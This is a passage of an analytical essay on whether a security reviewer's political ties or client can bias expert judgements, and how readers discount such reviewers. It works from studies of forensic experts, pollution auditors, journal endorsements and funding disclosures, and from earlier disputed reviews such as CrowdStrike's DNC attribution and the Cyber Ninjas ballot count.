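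These studies give little support to the idea that politics affects expert judgement on every subject. The two clearest gaps appeared on questions where the parties already disagreed, such as abortion or the effects of a president's economic policy. It is plausible that loose methods make the problem worse, but this is unproven because the best evidence came from the disputed immigration experiment.

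### Experts who believed they had a side

Lawyers in American courts hire psychologists to assess how dangerous an offender is, and the prosecution's expert tends to see more danger than the defence's. That alone proves little about the experts, because lawyers look for people who are likely to help them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie used deception to remove this selection effect. He recruited more than 100 practising forensic experts by offering them free training, then hired them to assess what they thought were live cases. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

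In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) report on 108 psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Big Think, each of them scored the same four historical case files on two standard instruments. Hare's Psychopathy Checklist requires judging traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R predicts sexual reoffending mainly from recorded facts such as age and past convictions.

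Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The gap between the two groups' averages reached 0.85 standard deviations (d = 0.85), where the standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the client had no effect. The gaps were generally wider on the Psychopathy Checklist, which leaves more to the expert's discretion.

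The 0.85 gap is the largest, not the average, and the authors claim an effect only among "some" experts. There was no neutral group, so we can't tell whether one side or both moved. The experts also knew less about the consequences than a real witness would. They faced no cross-examination, which might have made them more careful, but they also spent little time with a legal team that might have won them over.

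The experts did not recognise the problem in themselves. Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini later sent them their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that, even then, public-sector experts thought other kinds of expert were the vulnerable ones. A reviewer's sincere assurance that neither client nor party affects her is therefore weak evidence, although she may well be right.

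### How Gujarat changed its pollution audits

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to get a yearly pollution audit from a private firm. Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the customer to a more lenient rival.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They drew lots to put about half of the plants on new terms and left the rest on the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

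- **Assignment.** The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers allocated auditors to plants at random, so a reputation for leniency won no business.
- **Payment.** The money came from a central pool and not from the plant. Each auditor got a flat fee set in advance, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements, and a plant could not punish a bad report by withholding it.
- **Checking.** Engineers independent of the auditors revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the same pollution readings. The auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
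- **Reward.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Reports under the old system were almost worthless because auditors typically wrote down readings just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants on the old terms were breaking the limit, when the true share was 59%. Auditors on the new terms were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Plants on the new terms then cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn their true emissions.

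The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes had the most effect. Random assignment, central payment and checking were introduced together. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, so a comparison of the two years would mix its effect with that of whatever else auditors had learned by then. The changes may also depend on one another. An auditor on a flat fee with no checks could save money by inventing the readings, and an auditor who faced checks but still needed the plant's business would have to weigh the risk of being caught against the risk of losing the client.

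The results therefore support the package as a whole, and give no good reason to think that any one part would be enough. If an AI company paid its reviewer through an intermediary but still chose the reviewer, and nobody repeated the tests, it would have adopted only one of the reform's four parts.

The Gujarat study also measures more than bias, since some of its auditors were presumably lying, whereas Murrie's experts seem to have believed their scores. It shows how bad audits can get when an auditor's income depends on the client and nobody checks, but it is a poor guide to what happens to a conscientious expert.

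### How the sizes compare

The researchers measured different things, so any ranking is rough, but Kempf and Tsoutsoura's figures can be put on the same scale as Murrie's. Ratings changed in about 10% of quarters, and the average change, counting the other quarters as zero, was about 0.12 notches. This implies a standard deviation of at least 0.37 notches per quarter. If one quarter's change does not help predict the next, the standard deviation over a 16-quarter term is four times as large, or about 1.5 notches. Dividing the political gap of 0.21 notches by 1.5 gives a d of about 0.14.

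Assuming the doctors' ratings of seriousness had a standard deviation of two to three points, a one-point gap gives a d between 0.33 and 0.5.

These figures can replace the invented leaning in the earlier example, where a neutral reviewer's "minor" raised the probability that a flaw was minor from 50% to 82%. Suppose reviewers' impressions of how serious a flaw is follow a bell curve, and a reviewer says "minor" when her impression falls below a certain line. Each study compared two opposed groups, so one reviewer's loyalty might shift her impression by half the measured gap. The last column of the table shows the probability that a flaw she calls "minor" is minor, if her loyalty shifts her toward that answer.

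| Source of the leaning | Gap between the two groups (d) | Chance that the flaw is minor if she says "minor" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82% |
| Party, as among credit analysts over a presidential term | about 0.14 | 81% |
| Party, as among doctors on politicised issues | 0.33 to 0.5 (assumed spread) | 77% to 79% |
| Client, as among forensic experts at the largest gap | 0.85 | 74% |

The largest client effect lowers the reader's confidence by about eight points, and the political effects lower it by between one and five. The reviewer in the earlier example, who said "minor" half the time regardless of the evidence, lowered it by 21. If honest security experts behave like honest experts elsewhere, the danger is smaller than in that example.

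The effect in Gujarat was much larger. If 59% of plants broke the limit and auditors reported only 7% of plants as doing so, they passed about 88% of the violators, assuming they never accused a clean plant. If a plant had a 50% chance of being clean, a clean report from such an auditor would raise that chance to only 53%. If auditors gave 80% fewer false passes, a clean report would raise it to about 85%.

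The ranking in the table could change with better data. The forensic figure is a maximum, and the average would be smaller. The credit figure probably understates the effect of politics, because it is the gap divided by the spread of rating changes across very different firms. Murrie's team divided their gap by the spread among experts judging the same offender, which is usually narrower. If the spread in analysts' views of the same firm were half the spread across firms, the credit figure would double to 0.28.

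The client seems to be the larger worry on most technical questions. Murrie found a client effect among experts he had assigned to a side, and Duflo and her colleagues reduced misreporting by changing the auditors' terms. Researchers found little or no political gap on questions the parties did not dispute. The doctors are the best counterexample, because the gap between the parties on marijuana, abortion and guns may have been nearly as large as an ordinary client effect. A reviewer's political association therefore deserves more attention once the question itself has become partisan.

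### What carries over to a security review

The question about Fable quickly became partisan. Katie Moussouris was assessing a technical paper, but by June 13 the question of how serious the flaw was had also become a question of whether the administration was right. Her position resembled that of the credit analysts, whose ratings depended partly on whether they thought the president's policies would work.

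The resemblance is closest for her recommendation, because her claim that the export controls would harm American defenders was a forecast about the effects of government policy, and Kempf and Tsoutsoura found partisan gaps in forecasts of that kind. If a reviewer did oppose the president's party, these findings would be a reason to expect her to foresee more harm from his order, but a much weaker reason to think she had misreported what Fable wrote in response to a prompt. Rating the flaw's severity falls somewhere between forecasting and reporting, and in June 2026 no agreed scale limited the reviewer's discretion. A rating made under those conditions had more in common with the Psychopathy Checklist than with an instrument based on recorded facts.

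If naming ivermectin changed how partisans read a study, as in Levin's experiment, naming Anthropic might change how they read a report on a jailbreak. The risk applies to officials and readers as well as to the reviewer, and by then many of them had strong opinions about the company.

The evidence on client influence applies less well to Moussouris than to professional evaluators. The experts in Murrie's experiment were paid and believed that one side had hired them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fee from the effect of belonging to a team. Moussouris said she was unpaid, which should reduce the concern about bias towards Anthropic, but by an unknown amount, because Anthropic still chose her. An expert called in by the White House would have raised the same concern about bias towards the White House.

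The Gujarat evidence is more relevant to organisations that review models repeatedly and need the developers' cooperation to continue. Like the auditors, they may lose work or access if they displease a company. But they publish under their own names for specialists who would notice bad work, whereas the Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator who had little chance of spotting a false reading. Invented results therefore seem much less likely in AI reviews, and subtler bias, such as softer wording or a narrower question, seems more likely.

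Repeat measurement is probably the reform that carries over best to AI reviews. It worked in Gujarat because an engineer could return to the same chimney within weeks and repeat the reading. A second tester can similarly retry a jailbreak if the old version of the model is still available. Pooling reports is harder to copy. Duflo and her colleagues could see that readings clustered just under the legal limit because they had hundreds of reports on the same pollutants. Outside reviews of AI models are still too few, and their questions too varied, for anyone to look for such a pattern.

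No published study appears to measure political bias among security reviewers or evaluators of AI models, or how much their clients sway them. All the figures above come from other professions. Researchers could easily adapt Murrie's design by giving security specialists the same jailbreak report, telling half of them that the developer wanted their opinion and the other half that the government did, and asking everyone to rate the flaw on a common scale. They could collect party registration separately, as Hersh and Goldenberg did.

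Such a study would detect a large client effect much more easily than a small political one. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations. A gap as large as Murrie's biggest would need about 22 people per group, and one like the doctors' might need 64 or more. A political gap as small as the credit analysts' would need about 800 specialists from each party, which is probably more than are qualified to judge an attack on a frontier model.

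## How political labels and disclosures change what people believe

An expert's politics seem to have little effect on technical judgements that the parties do not dispute, but a party label may still have a large effect on the people who read those judgements. Some loss of trust can be reasonable. If a reviewer's loyalty makes her more likely to call a serious flaw minor, readers should be somewhat less confident when she calls a flaw minor. That loss of trust is a justified discount, and any loss beyond it is a prejudiced discount.

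Based on the earlier estimates from credit analysts and doctors, a reader who knows that a reviewer is loyal to a party should lower the chance that a "minor" verdict is right by one to five percentage points. If the reader thinks there is only a one in five chance that the reviewer's party label is true, the reduction should be about one point at most.

Readers can justifiably discount a reviewer's verdict when it suits her political side, but they should give at least full weight to a verdict that goes against it. The discount should shrink as they see more evidence that she is accurate. People seem to discount experts in roughly this way in some settings but not in others.

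### What an endorsement did to trust in Nature

The scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 US presidential election and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how learning this affects people, using an online experiment with 4,260 American adults in July and August 2021. A random half read a short summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that Nature is one of the world's most prestigious scientific journals.

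Zhang then compared the answers of the 3,885 participants who preferred Biden or Trump. The table shows the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations of all participants' answers.

| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Nature is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Nature is unbiased on contentious issues | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
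| US scientists are unbiased on contentious issues | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| At least 90% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

Trump supporters already trusted Nature less than Biden supporters did. Nature's endorsement of Biden doubled the gap in how impartial the two groups thought the journal was, and made the gap in how knowledgeable they thought it was about 3.5 times as large. The endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of either candidate.

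Nature's endorsement also changed what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for Nature's article. The share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had heard about it. Participants could also ask for an article from the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, so a reader who only slightly doubted Nature lost little by going elsewhere. Readers who doubted Katie Moussouris in June 2026 apparently had no such alternative.

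Part of the loss of trust in Nature may have been justified. Before the experiment, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that Nature had endorsed anyone. Among Trump supporters, trust fell two to three times as much in those who had answered "not likely at all" as in those who were sure there had been an endorsement. Zhang takes this as a sign that participants were updating on information, because news should change people's minds more if they didn't already know it. If the message had only put them in a partisan mood, their earlier expectations should have made no difference.

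But trust also fell among Trump supporters who had already been sure that Nature had endorsed a candidate. Zhang did not ask them which candidate they thought it was, so they could still have learned that from the message. The message could also have provoked hostility.

The largest number in the table is harder to justify. Trump supporters lowered their rating of Nature's knowledge more than their rating of its impartiality, even though endorsing a candidate is fairly direct evidence about a journal's impartiality and much weaker evidence about its knowledge of science. They could reply that a journal that misjudged Trump's record on the pandemic must know less about the pandemic than they had thought, but that reasoning is coherent only for someone already confident that Trump had done well.

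The climate result suggests a limit to the damage. Zhang showed participants a statement about scientists' agreement on climate change and reminded one group of the endorsement. He mistakenly attributed the statement to Nature, when it came from a sister journal. The reminder had no clear effect on belief in the statement. Most Americans had presumably already made up their minds about climate change, so a label might matter more for a claim they had never heard, such as one about a jailbreak.

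Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran Zhang's analysis on his data and added some new tests. They confirmed the large fall in Trump supporters' trust in Nature but found weaker evidence that trust in scientists generally had fallen. They did not repeat the experiment with new participants. Zhang surveyed each participant only once, so the effect may have faded within days without his study detecting it.

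Zhang contrasts his result with a 2017 experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for particular climate policies lost little or no credibility. He suggests that backing a candidate is a stronger form of advocacy than backing a policy. If so, Moussouris's open campaign against the export controls may have reduced trust in her less than the words "radical Democrat" did. But Zhang studied a real endorsement, Nature's support for Biden. He did not test a label that opponents assert without evidence, which readers may be less likely to believe.

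### Political agreement and an unrelated task

Scientific journals take positions on public policy, so their politics might be relevant to their work. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) instead used a task with no possible connection to politics. The researchers recruited Americans online and asked them to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". They had assigned the answers at random, but participants didn't know that.

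Participants alternated between sorting shapes and saying whether they agreed with political statements, such as one on lowering the voting age. After each answer they saw how another person had responded. These "people" were really four computer programs:

- one agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and was right about 80% of the shapes;
- one agreed on 80% of the statements and was right about 50% of the shapes, which is no better than guessing;
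- one agreed on 20% of the statements and was right about 80% of the shapes;
- one agreed on 20% of the statements and was right about 50% of the shapes.

Participants then rated each source's skill with shapes on a scale from 0 to 100. Finally, they sorted 120 new shapes, choosing which of two sources to consult for each one. The researchers had promised a bonus for good performance, so participants had a reason to pick accurate sources. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice; 97 people completed it the first time and 101 the second.

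| Source | Skill rating, experiments 1 and 2 | Share of choices, experiments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% |
| Like-minded, guessing | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% |
| Opposed, accurate | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% |
| Opposed, guessing | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% |

Participants rated a politically like-minded source 9 to 13 points above an equally accurate political opponent. Being right 80% of the time instead of 50% raised a source's rating by only 4 to 7 points. In both experiments, participants thought a like-minded source who was right 50% of the time was better at the shape task than an opponent who was right 80% of the time.

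They also consulted the guesser more often than the accurate opponent, but that difference was statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.038) and not in the second (p = 0.11). In both experiments, they showed a clear general preference for like-minded sources.

We can use the table to estimate how much these choices reduced the accuracy of the advice participants received. If the sources stayed as accurate as before, someone who chose an accurate source whenever one was available would have received correct advice 75% of the time, compared with 65% for someone who chose at random. Participants got about 67%, so they benefited very little from having seen how accurate the sources were.

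Marks and colleagues explain this by the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is good in one respect is good in others. People liked the sources who shared their politics, so they overrated those sources' skill. In a statistical analysis, the inflated ratings accounted for part of people's preference for consulting like-minded sources and for all of those sources' extra influence on their answers.

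Politics affected whom participants asked more than whom they believed. When the accurate opponent disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 52% in the second, compared with 57% and 45% for the like-minded guesser. People listened to accurate opponents once they had chosen to hear from them, so the bigger danger for a reviewer with an unwelcome label may be that the other side never reads her report.

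The experiments probably overstate the bias of ordinary readers. To reach the final stage, participants had to pass a test on which sources were most similar to them, and 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second did not pass. The people who remained had noticed the sources' politics, but because there was no similar test on accuracy, some may never have worked out which sources were good at the task. They had also seen each source sort only 20 shapes.

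### Agreement as evidence of expertise

Readers of a security review usually know its verdict, which can affect how expert the reviewer seems to them. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman studied how Americans judge scientists with elite credentials. People were much more likely to accept a scientist as an "expert" when the scientist took a position that fitted their own cultural values, UPI (2010) reported. Each side counts different people as experts, so each can sincerely think that the experts agree with it. Kahan said the problem was not that one side believes science and the other distrusts it.

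Even an unprejudiced reader would trust a reviewer less for contradicting what he already believes. Suppose he is 90% sure that a flaw is serious and thinks there is a 50% chance that the reviewer is competent. A competent reviewer is right 90% of the time, and an incompetent one guesses at random. If she says the flaw is serious, his estimate of the chance that she is competent rises from 50% to 62%. If she says it is minor, his estimate falls to 26%. He is using what he already believes to judge her, as anyone would with a doctor who denied that smoking causes cancer.

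But he should also become less sure about the flaw. By the same figures, her verdict of "minor" should raise his probability that the flaw is minor from 10% to 21%. If he first decides that she is probably incompetent because of her verdict, and then uses her incompetence to discount that verdict again, his estimate rises only to 15%. If he decides that anyone who says such a thing is no expert, it stays at 10%. He can therefore be justified in respecting the reviewer less, but if he began by thinking she might be competent, he isn't justified in leaving his estimate unchanged.

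Other researchers dispute how widely Kahan's theory applies. It implies that telling the public about a scientific consensus will only drive people further apart, because they attend to evidence selectively. Van der Linden (2017) argues in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that this prediction has largely failed, though he was defending his own team's work against Kahan's criticism. His objection concerns messages about a consensus, not the experiment on individual scientists. If he is right, a report that many specialists agree on may persuade hostile readers better than a report by one specialist.

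### Newspaper readers who allowed for bias

Voters seem to handle a newspaper's leaning more sensibly. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) combined daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns with the dates on which newspapers endorsed a candidate. About 12% of the 32,014 people in the sample were surveyed after their newspaper's endorsement, so the researchers could compare a paper's readers before and after it endorsed a candidate.

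They began with a model of how a rational voter would treat an endorsement. A newspaper learns something about the candidates' relative quality, in the form of a signal that follows a bell curve. High values favour the Democrat. The paper endorses the Democrat if the signal is above a bar p, and otherwise endorses the Republican. A left-leaning paper has a low bar. Voters see only the endorsement, so they have to infer the average signal behind it:

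credibility of a Democratic endorsement = φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p))

credibility of a Republican endorsement = φ(p) / Φ(p)

Here φ(p) is the height of the bell curve at the bar and Φ(p) is the share of the curve below it. Knight and Chiang estimated each paper's chance of endorsing the Democrat from its owner and its readers' preferences. Putting three of their estimates for 2000 into the formulas gives these values:

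| Newspaper | Chance of endorsing the Democrat | Credibility if it endorses the Democrat | Credibility if it endorses the Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| Washington Post | 54% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | 1.49 | 0.30 |

A Republican endorsement from the New York Times would carry about nine times as much information as the Democratic one it gave. It would carry twice as much as an endorsement from the nearly neutral Washington Post, because the Times would need much stronger evidence before endorsing a Republican.

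Surprising endorsements persuaded more readers than predictable ones, roughly as the model predicts. Knight and Chiang estimate that the predictable endorsements by the New York Times and the Dallas Morning News each persuaded less than 1% of readers to switch, while surprising endorsements by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times persuaded about 3%. When they treated all endorsements as equally credible, they found no significant effect on average.

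The evidence is weaker than in a randomised experiment. When Knight and Chiang allowed for separate trends among each newspaper's readers, the result was significant only at the 90% level. It lost significance when they estimated a newspaper's leaning from everyone in its area, not only its readers. But it was stronger among politically moderate readers, which counts against the idea that partisan newspapers had fewer readers left to persuade. Chiang and Knight (2011) reported the same main finding in the later journal version.

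The voters in this study gave more weight to endorsements that went against a paper's political leaning than to those that fitted it, which is how a justified discount should work. The Trump supporters in Zhang's study, by contrast, lost interest in Nature's vaccine articles regardless of what the articles might say. This may be because the newspaper readers had chosen their paper and knew it well, while most of Zhang's participants presumably knew little about Nature beyond its reputation and which candidate it had endorsed. Similarly, a reader who first learns of a security specialist from a news story about her politics knows little else about her.

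### How doctors treated funding statements

Disclosure could help if it replaced rumours about a reviewer with facts that readers can weigh. Medical researchers have long had to say who paid for a trial. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested what doctors do with that information. The researchers approached 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part.

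Each doctor read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial, using features such as sample size, blinding and the number of patients who dropped out, and randomly gave each summary one of three funding disclosures. Because the same trial could appear with different disclosures, they could separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the trial's quality.

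The doctors had more confidence in rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. But according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, they also considered a trial less rigorous if a drug company had funded it, and were less likely to act on it. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Disclosure therefore lowered trust when the funder had a stake in the result, and seems to have raised it only when doctors already respected the funder.

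Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down company-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were good or bad. That seems too crude, because random assignment and blinding exist partly to stop researchers from steering the results toward the answer they want. A funder should therefore have less room to influence a trial that uses them well.

The doctors may have been right to be skeptical, because a company can run a flawless trial and still choose a weak rival drug for comparison, or publish only the trials that went well. A summary would not reveal either. Commentators at the New England Journal of Medicine, which published the study, disagreed about the lesson. The journal ran an editorial titled "Believe the Data", while its blog ran a post titled *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). The experiment can't show how far the doctors should have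 trusted the results, because the drugs did not exist.

According to the same blog post, participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. Some may have been more suspicious than they would be in their own practices because they knew the researchers were watching for it.

A funding statement would deserve more weight in the Fable dispute than in Kesselheim's study. The doctors in that study could see how many patients a trial had and whether it was blinded. Readers of Moussouris's post could not see the methods in Amazon's paper, so one of the few ways they could judge her post was by who had chosen her and on what terms.

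### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Unlike the doctors in that study, who could only react to a disclosure, an adviser who has to disclose a conflict can change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers who had disclosed a conflict could give more biased advice than before. People who received biased advice also did not discount it enough, even when they knew about the conflict.

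Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who has disclosed her conflict of interest may feel that she has done her duty and has less need to hold back (moral licence). She may also overstate her advice because she expects people to discount it (strategic exaggeration).

Disclosure can leave readers worse off. Suppose a reviewer privately rates a flaw 6 out of 10, and her client wants a low score. If she hides her link to the client, she lowers the score to 5. Readers believe her and are wrong by one point. If she discloses the link, she feels free to say 3. Readers now suspect her and add one point, which gives 4, so they are wrong by two. Disclosure harms them here because she lowered her score by two extra points and they corrected for only one. It would have helped if they had added three points.

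Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, followed this up with further studies, including two on strategic exaggeration and moral licence. Other laboratories have not always found disclosure harmful. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that the experiments disagree, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the problem. They argue that experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. Cain has an interest in defending his earlier finding, but the forensic experts who scored offenders differently for each side lend the argument some support. They seemed to believe their own scores, and readers would find that kind of bias much harder to correct than a deliberate lie.

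Deck and Tracy conclude in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to protect, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The advisers they tested told clients about the value of jars of coins, and had a reason to make one jar seem more valuable. Those clients could eventually count the money, but the severity of a jailbreak is much harder to check, so a security reviewer may keep her good name for years after a wrong verdict.

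These findings are a reason to remove conflicts where possible, and to doubt that a line at the end of a report will undo their effects. They are only a weak reason to keep conflicts secret, because readers can't correct for a conflict they don't know about, and those who found out later might well trust the reviewer even less. Disclosure is more useful if it helps readers judge how much to correct, for instance by including the number of reviewers the company asked.

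Moussouris's statement that Anthropic was not paying her was a different kind of disclosure, because it denied a conflict and so gave readers a reason to trust her more. It did not weaken the political label, and it is hard to see what disclosure could have. If she had said she was a Democrat, she would have provided the first evidence for the label, and some readers would probably have reacted as Zhang's Trump supporters did. If she had denied it, many of the same readers might not have believed her. By saying nothing, she left other people to describe her politics.

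### Checking a discount for prejudice

Readers can't easily tell whether they are right to discount a reviewer's verdict because of her supposed politics. Asking themselves whether they would have accepted the opposite verdict from her doesn't help much. An official who distrusted Moussouris when she said "minor" would probably have accepted "serious" from her, either because he fairly gave more weight to a verdict that went against her supposed leaning or because he was prejudiced and wanted to hear it.

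Changing both the reviewer's side and the verdict is a more revealing test. Suppose a specialist with known ties to the administration had read Amazon's paper and called the flaw serious, a verdict that would have suited his side just as "minor" was supposed to suit Moussouris's. An official who would discount both verdicts by about the same amount is allowing for bias. If he would quote the friendly specialist without hesitation, most of his distrust of Moussouris has some other source. Her supporters can try the same test. Many of them would presumably have asked hard questions about a White House ally who had read a private paper and could not show it to anyone. They had equally good reason to ask those questions about a reviewer Anthropic had picked.

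## Earlier security reviews by reviewers accused of taking sides

An experiment can show how people react to a political label within minutes. Real disputes last longer, and sometimes opponents come to accept a verdict or new evidence disproves it. Four earlier reviews have had years for either to happen. A security firm blamed Russia for a break-in at the Democratic National Committee, a contractor recounted Arizona ballots for Republican senators, a research company assessed attacks on voting machines for their manufacturer, and a British centre funded by Huawei examined the company's code.

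The same questions apply to each review: who commissioned it, what link raised doubts about the reviewer, whether outsiders could check the evidence, whether the verdict suited the reviewer's supposed side, and what, if anything, settled the matter.

### CrowdStrike and the Democratic National Committee

Lawyers for the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, called the security firm CrowdStrike on April 30, 2016, two days after a contractor noticed strange activity on the DNC's network. CrowdStrike studied the intruders for about six weeks and then removed them. On June 14 it announced that two groups linked to Russian intelligence had broken in separately, one in the summer of 2015 and the other in April 2016.

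That conclusion suited the client, since an attack by a foreign state was less embarrassing than a leak by an employee. Shawn Henry, who ran CrowdStrike's investigations business, later told Congress that "we were hired to protect the client". Such work is normally meant to get intruders out, but a firm hired for that purpose is not a neutral investigator. CrowdStrike (2020) responds to the charge of partisanship by noting that the firm also protects Republican organisations.

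The FBI may have blamed the Russian government, as CrowdStrike later did, before the DNC hired the firm. The FBI first warned the DNC in September 2015, and a DNC contractor testified that it was already blaming Russia then. If he remembered correctly, the DNC's choice of investigator cannot explain the conclusion that Russia was responsible.

Other firms then checked part of CrowdStrike's work. Lemos (2016) reported in *More Security Firms Attribute DNC Server Breach to Russian Hackers* that Fidelis Cybersecurity had analysed the malware itself and agreed with CrowdStrike. The samples presumably came from the original investigation of the DNC's network, so Fidelis was testing how CrowdStrike interpreted the evidence more than how it collected it. A former head of FBI cyber investigations in New York told Fortune (2016) he also found the attribution convincing. But James Clapper, then Director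 of National Intelligence, said in late July that he was not "quite ready yet" to name a culprit, which suggests that the government did not simply take CrowdStrike's word.

CrowdStrike gave the FBI exact copies of the hard drives, but not the machines. The company says this is standard practice because the copies hold the evidence. It has still had to deny for years that it took the servers away, and to rebut a false claim that its owner is Ukrainian.

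In January 2017 the intelligence agencies published an assessment that Russian intelligence had broken into the DNC. The Senate Intelligence Committee, under a Republican chairman, spent years examining that assessment. Its vice chairman, the Democrat Mark Warner, told Roll Call (2020) that the conclusions "were well-supported". Warner's office said the committee's whole inquiry involved more than 200 interviews and over a million pages of documents. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate report details ‘counterintelligence threat’ posed by Russian influence campaign*, the senators also criticized how the FBI had dealt with the DNC over the hack.

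CrowdStrike was more confident that Russians had been inside the network than that data had left it. Henry testified that the firm had "indicators" of theft but no concrete evidence, because no sensor had recorded the files leaving. Special Counsel Robert Mueller later reported that Russian officers had stolen thousands of documents from the DNC and a related committee.

The ongoing partisan dispute is over a different claim, about motive. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard bypasses CIA, declassifies GOP intel report on 2016 election* describes a later Republican report disputing that Vladimir Putin had favoured Trump. That report could be right about Putin's preferences even if CrowdStrike was right about the intruders.

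### Cyber Ninjas and the Maricopa County ballots

Republicans in the Arizona Senate wanted another audit of the 2020 vote in Maricopa County, the state's largest, where Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump. Courthouse News reports that two audits had already found no significant errors. When the county refused a third, the Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a security firm that had never audited an election. The firm counted 2.1 million ballots by hand, looked for watermarks under ultraviolet light, measured the paper's thickness and searched it for bamboo fibres, according to Law & Crime.

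On the question most people cared about, the reviewers contradicted the side that hired them. Doug Logan, the firm's chief executive, said the hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer, Bradner and Rappard of CNN reported in September 2021. That widened Biden's lead in the county from 45,109 votes to 45,469.

By the earlier arithmetic, a verdict that goes against a reviewer's leaning deserves as much weight as a neutral reviewer's. But neither deserves any weight if the test behind it is worthless, and the Cyber Ninjas count may have been close to worthless. According to a news report reproduced on Election Law Blog, three election analysts went through tens of thousands of records that later became public and concluded that nobody could validate or repeat the count, and that the firm had not even established how many ballots there were. They accused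 the firm of making up the results.

Whether or not the analysts are right about the made-up numbers, the close match with the official totals is weak evidence that the count was accurate, because those totals had been public for months. The margin changed by 360 votes in 2.1 million ballots, or about one for every 5,800. Such a match would be good evidence of careful counting if the counters had not known what answer to expect.

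Both sides cited the parts of the review that suited them. Maricopa County, which had refused to take part in a third audit, announced that the draft report "confirms the county's canvass". Karen Fann, the Republican president of the state Senate, said in Good Morning America's *GOP-led review of Arizona ballots reaffirms Biden's win* that she found this sort of thing ironic, since critics had been calling the review a sham. She had a point, because people who think a method is worthless should not cite its results, even against the other side. But Fann, who accepted the count, also told reporters that the review had uncovered broken election laws and gaps in the custody of ballots, according to The Washington Times (2021).

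The Cyber Ninjas review cost millions of dollars and added almost no reliable evidence about who won Maricopa County. The best evidence that Biden won there was still the official count and the two earlier audits.

### MITRE and the Georgia voting machines

The two sides in the Georgia dispute mostly agreed that an expert could break into a voting machine in a laboratory, but they disagreed about what that proved. In 2017 a group of voters and an election-integrity organisation sued the state over its old machines, and they later extended the suit to its new ones from Dominion Voting Systems. The court let the plaintiffs' experts test one of the new machines under video surveillance.

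J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, did the work with Drew Springall of Auburn University. Halderman (2023) writes that they spent about 12 person-weeks on it and found flaws in nearly every part an attacker could reach. The most dangerous flaw concerned the file that defines the ballot on each machine. Election workers copy this file from a county's central computer to all the county's machines, so an attacker who altered it could plant malicious software on every machine.

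Dominion's lawyers then hired MITRE, a not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the federal government, to review Halderman's claims. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) states on its opening page that the reviewers had no access to the machines or to Halderman's attack tools. They assumed that his attacks worked as he described and asked whether anyone could use them to change the result of a Georgia election.

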